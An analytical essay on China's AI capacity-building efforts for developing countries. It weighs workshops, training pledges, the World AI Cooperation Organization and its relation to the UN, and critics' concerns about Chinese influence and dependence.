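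A country can benefit from AI before it has all three inputs. Karim (2026) reports in *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* that Kiribati, a Pacific state of scattered islands, has recovered about $2 million in illegal-fishing fines with the help of AI monitoring. In the same article, Kanni Wignaraja, the UN Development Programme's director for the region, calls such successes "wins within a system the Pacific did not design", which is close to Liang's complaint.

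Cai and Guan also connect weak capacity to weak influence over rules, a link Liang leaves out. Developing countries have the most influence in the General Assembly, whose resolutions are not binding. Specialised bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization write most of the technical standards, and developing countries have few experts and little representation in them. A country can still begin making domestic AI policy without much computing power. In 2023 Rwanda, which had almost none, became the first African country to adopt a dedicated AI policy.

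Cai and Guan expect members of the Global South to form looser alliances on particular issues, such as affordable computing, open models and local-language data, rather than act as one bloc. The stronger members care more about their own industries and influence over standards, while the weaker ones want infrastructure and finance. India and Rwanda, for example, could easily vote together on the price of computing time and then disagree about whose standards should apply to it.

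## What China's programmes have delivered and what critics say

Liang thinks China is already giving developing countries much of the help they need. On 27 July 2025 he told Global Times that a Chinese action plan would let more developing countries and small companies take part in AI innovation, and he called this "a fair sharing of development opportunities". He was almost certainly talking about the 2025 governance plan, which is the subject of the article that reports his remark, *China issues action plan for global AI governance* (Zhang and Chen, 2025). The article mentions the 2024 capacity plan just before his remark, so readers could easily think he meant that one.

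In its non-binding 2025 governance plan, China calls on governments, companies, international organisations and research institutes to cooperate on AI, for example through a cross-border open-source community. According to People's Daily, the plan's principles include safety, respect for sovereignty and a focus on development.

Two months later, Premier Li Qiang proposed the AI+ International Cooperation Initiative in New York. Liang, who calls the initiative "a public good", told China Daily that it had five priorities: public welfare, technological progress, industry, culture and talent. It builds on a domestic programme for putting AI to work across the economy, and Liang thinks other countries can learn from China's experience. He argues that past industrial revolutions succeeded because people adopted new technology widely, and that invention alone was not enough.

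In October he made a similar case for China's Global Governance Initiative, a broader proposal for reforming international institutions. According to CGTN, he said it could help build a system "that is not about winners or losers".

### In what sense these are public goods

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less of it for others and the supplier cannot easily keep anyone out. An open AI model comes close, because one clinic can download it without depriving another. Computing time does not qualify, and neither does a place on a training course, because only one official can take each place and the host decides whom to invite.

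Liang has a doctorate in economics and will know this definition, but he seems to be using the looser one common in Chinese diplomacy, where a public good is anything useful that a country offers to the world. The 2025 governance plan opens by calling AI itself "an international public good that benefits humanity". Liang goes further and applies the term to a Chinese proposal. A published proposal does meet the economist's definition, as any published document does, because everyone can read it and nobody can use it up.

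He would have a stronger case with open models. People's Daily reported in July 2026 that users had downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times. The figure shows that the models are easy to get, but one developer can download the same model many times, and the total doesn't show how many downloads were in poor countries. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba released these models for their own reasons, and DeepSeek had become famous months before the 2025 governance plan existed.

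It is also hard to say what the AI+ initiative has achieved, because it mostly encourages countries to apply AI in their own industries, and some countries would have done so anyway. Liu (2026) does describe practical partnerships and projects in *How China's 'AI+' initiative is powering shared global growth*.

### Workshops and pledges

Workshops are the clearest thing China's programmes have delivered. China held the first in Shanghai in September 2024 and the second at Tsinghua from 12 to 17 May 2025. China Daily counted 37 representatives from 35 developing countries at the second. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu At the Opening Ceremony*, told them that they would meet Chinese experts and visit companies to see AI used in education, travel and health care. The fourth, at Peking University from 7 to 12 September 2026, drew representatives from 37 countries,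 according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026).

China promised ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025 in its 2024 capacity plan. The first workshop took place before the plan and the fourth after the deadline, so at most two in this series can count. China may still have reached ten by including other seminars, which the plan's wording allows.

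Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026) lists three new promises Xi Jinping made at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. China would offer developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, develop AI application centres with six regional groups, and help 30 countries use MAZU, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. The six groups are BRICS, the African Union, the Arab League, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States.

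| Promise | Made in | Progress by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025 | September 2024 | At most two from the main workshop series |
| A global AI cooperation organisation | July 2025 | 38 founding members; China has ratified the agreement |
| 5,000 training places over five years | July 2026 | One week-long workshop, with 37 countries |
| AI application centres with six regional groups | July 2026 | A China-ASEAN centre was already at work |
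| MAZU in 30 countries | July 2026 | China had launched the MAZU initiative a year earlier |

The training pledge is much larger than the workshops held so far. Its 5,000 places over five years come to 1,000 a year, which would take 27 workshops a year the size of the one at Tsinghua. But if some 130 developing countries shared the places equally, each would get about eight a year.

The length of the courses matters as much as the number of places. Legal Daily reports that China's foreign ministry presented the September workshop as the first step in carrying out the pledge. In a week of talks and company visits, an official can learn what to ask a supplier and whom to call in Beijing, but not how to test a medical model. If most of the 5,000 places are on similar courses, they will do little to reduce the shortage of engineers that Liang describes. Longer technical courses would do more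 to reduce it, even with fewer places.

None of the three promises specifies an amount of computing power, although this is the best-documented shortage. In another Chinese plan, issued on the same day as Xi's speech, the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments call for more inclusive computing services and greater access to high-quality data, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026). This plan is separate from the 2024 capacity plan and the 2025 governance plan, but its eight areas of action overlap with both.

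There does not seem to be an independent evaluation of these programmes. In October 2026 China released its own progress report on the first two years of the capacity plan. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said when presenting it that China had kept its word, but the remarks Xinhua reported included no figures. China also publishes a yearly collection of cooperation stories, which contained ten in 2026. The stories can show that a project exists, but China has an incentive to leave out failures.

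Foreign officials have praised the workshops. At Tsinghua, Zambia's ambassador to the UN, Chola Milambo, thanked China for its generosity and mentioned its help with weather warnings and farming. A Kenyan official, John Nusu Nwamanzi, hoped to take home useful ideas. Both spoke on the opening day, before anyone had finished the course. Zambia and China had also co-founded the UN group of friends on AI capacity building. An evaluator would learn more by visiting the same ministries a year later and asking what their staff can now do without help.

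### WAICO and the United Nations

China's largest step so far is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Li Qiang proposed such a body on the day China issued the 2025 governance plan, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), WAICO is meant to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair.

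The first members included Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Brazil. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among them. Russia, Belarus and Serbia also signed, so not all of WAICO's members are from the Global South, although Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the Global South's call. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed later, on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

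By 9 November the number of founding members had reached 38, and Xinhua reported that China was the first to ratify the agreement. China's legislature had approved it three days earlier. Guo said China would work to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building. WAICO was still being set up at that point, and it is too early to judge its work.

Caixin Global notes that WAICO is outside the UN system. The agreement commits it to upholding the purposes of the UN Charter, but that does not make it answerable to the General Assembly. Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the signing, said that more than 20 countries, including China, had joined the UN's own network for AI capacity building, and that the UN would soon propose a global fund for AI development.

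Xue Lan, the dean of Liang's institute, addressed this overlap in an interview with People's Daily, which Pekingnology published in English. He called it "a complete misconception" that WAICO might replace the UN in some areas. In his view, the UN, with 193 members, has the legitimacy and power to bring countries together, while WAICO can turn ideas into action.

This division of labour could work. WAICO's members could run courses, for instance, while the UN fund pays for computers in countries that cannot afford them. But the two could also compete. A small country with two officials who understand AI would have to decide whether to send them to Geneva or Shanghai, and a donor might give to whichever body it has more influence over.

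Liang does not seem to have commented publicly on WAICO. At a forum in July 2026, his institute, Tsinghua University's I-AIIG, presented WAICO and the UN's dialogue on AI governance as two recent developments to build on, but this does not establish Liang's own view.

WAICO fits some of Liang's published views better than others. In February 2025 he called for a coordinated global framework, and he has praised the AI+ initiative for its alignment with UN agreements. He also complained about exclusive circles. WAICO is open in that sense, since China invites other countries to join and nine did so within four months. But the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies outside China, did not sign, and WAICO cannot coordinate rules for those companies without US cooperation.

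The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which works on the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and energy. Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* lists India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the Philippines among its members. Shinan Hao of Shanghai International Studies University told Eco-Business that Chinese influence through WAICO could increase friction between the two groups, split regulation further and pressure developing countries to choose between them. This would go against Liang's hope for a system without winners and losers.

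Each group could limit the damage by accepting the other's safety tests. At the Shanghai conference, Guterres asked for mutually recognised standards on testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability. If a model that passed a test in Shanghai did not need another in Singapore, a country could belong to either group, or both, at little extra cost.

### Chinese influence and American chips

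*Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, a commentary in The Strategist, accepts that developing countries will welcome help but calls China's efforts largely self-serving. In his July speech, Xi objected to "overstretching" national security in AI, which the commentary interprets as an attack on US limits on China's access to American technology. It also quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who says China wants access to other countries' models, talent and chips because it needs them at this stage.

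The objection is largely right about China's motives. On the day the UN General Assembly adopted the 2024 resolution, China's ambassador used it to argue against US sanctions. Liang has also criticised American chip controls, and China would gain more than almost anyone if Washington lifted them.

Xue says the benefits of China's programmes "flow both ways", because Chinese companies may find work abroad installing AI and building infrastructure, and may learn from new uses that people develop there. This is a better defence than calling the programmes public goods, because a company that profits from a hospital system can still build a good one and has a reason to keep it running after diplomats lose interest.

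Some developing countries also have their own reasons to dislike the chip controls. According to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the United States relaxed its curbs for the United Arab Emirates after the country's support in the Iran conflict. Governments that cannot offer such support may reasonably worry about depending on American permission. But countries such as Rwanda mainly lack things other than chips, so aid would help them more than China's campaign against the controls.

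In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that WAICO could gradually change what governments regard as good practice by training officials, setting technical standards and building networks, even if it does not replace other bodies. He fears that this would make state control of information more acceptable and weaken human rights protections.

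Xue told Eco-Business that it was "a far-fetched fantasy" to see technical assistance as a chance for China to impose its values, and that China would surely welcome the United States if it joined in. But Caster's argument does not depend on anyone imposing values. An official who has to draft an AI law may copy China's because it is the only one she has studied. US participation would help, if China made a formal offer and Washington accepted, because officials would then learn from more than one country.

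Caster does not name a country that changed its AI rules after a Chinese course, and he concedes that China's leadership in AI governance is so far more aspiration than fact. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, doubts that WAICO will have much direct effect on principles. She describes it as mostly a container for projects China already runs with individual countries, and expects norms to spread through Chinese models and infrastructure instead.

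If Blablová is right, the quality of the models matters more than the wording of WAICO's agreement. She cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safety rules, than comparable Western ones. She adds that WAICO could make AI safer worldwide if it encouraged stricter testing. This would also strengthen the link between capacity building and safety, which is loose in Liang's argument. A useful course for visiting officials would teach them to test Chinese models and reject those that fail.

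### Replacing one dependence with another

Hao expects developing countries that adopt Chinese models, equipment and standards to become more closely tied to China. Hao compares this to a new phase of the Belt and Road, China's programme of building ports, railways and power plants abroad. A government that worries about relying on American companies could end up relying on Chinese ones.

Chinese officials answer that the goal is independent development. Yicai reports that Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin told the September 2026 workshop that capacity building should not be one-sided giving and should help countries gain the basic ability to develop AI on their own, and that their ability to govern it must improve at the same time. Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026) reports that Guo invited more countries to explore forms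 of cooperation. The Chinese progress report he was discussing also names independent development as the goal, with access to technology only as the starting point.

Xue is less optimistic about how independent developing countries can become. In the People's Daily interview, he said that perhaps only China and the United States now have the resources to develop the largest models, and that other countries will find their opportunities in applying them. This agrees with Liang's point about industrial revolutions. But a country that builds only applications needs someone else's model, so most of the Global South will remain partly dependent whatever China does.

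The terms of the dependence therefore matter more than whether it exists. Hernán Borisonik, an Argentine scholar visiting Fudan whom Yang interviewed, sees China's measures as an effective way to reduce structural inequality. They might help partly because a second supplier gives the buyer some bargaining power. Hao makes this argument for Southeast Asia, where countries could benefit from competition between China and the United States instead of having to rely on one of them. A country keeps this bargaining power only as long as it can switch suppliers.

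A health ministry that runs an open Chinese model on its own machines can replace it with an American or French one after some testing. Switching would be much harder if a Chinese company also ran the data centre, stored the patients' records in its own format and employed the only engineers who understood the system. Before signing a contract, the ministry could ask for the right to export its records, manuals in a language its staff can read, and local engineers to work on the system from the start.

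Free models might also stop improving. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, argues in the CEIAS collection that releasing models openly helps Chinese companies win users but leaves them little power to charge, and that fierce competition is already reducing their margins. If the companies ran short of money or began to charge, a ministry could keep its copy of a model but would have to find the next one elsewhere.

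MAZU will be a good test of the official answer because a weather service can measure the results. Forecasters could check whether its warnings are more accurate than their old ones, whether they can correct it with readings from their own stations, and whether it still works after the Chinese engineers leave.
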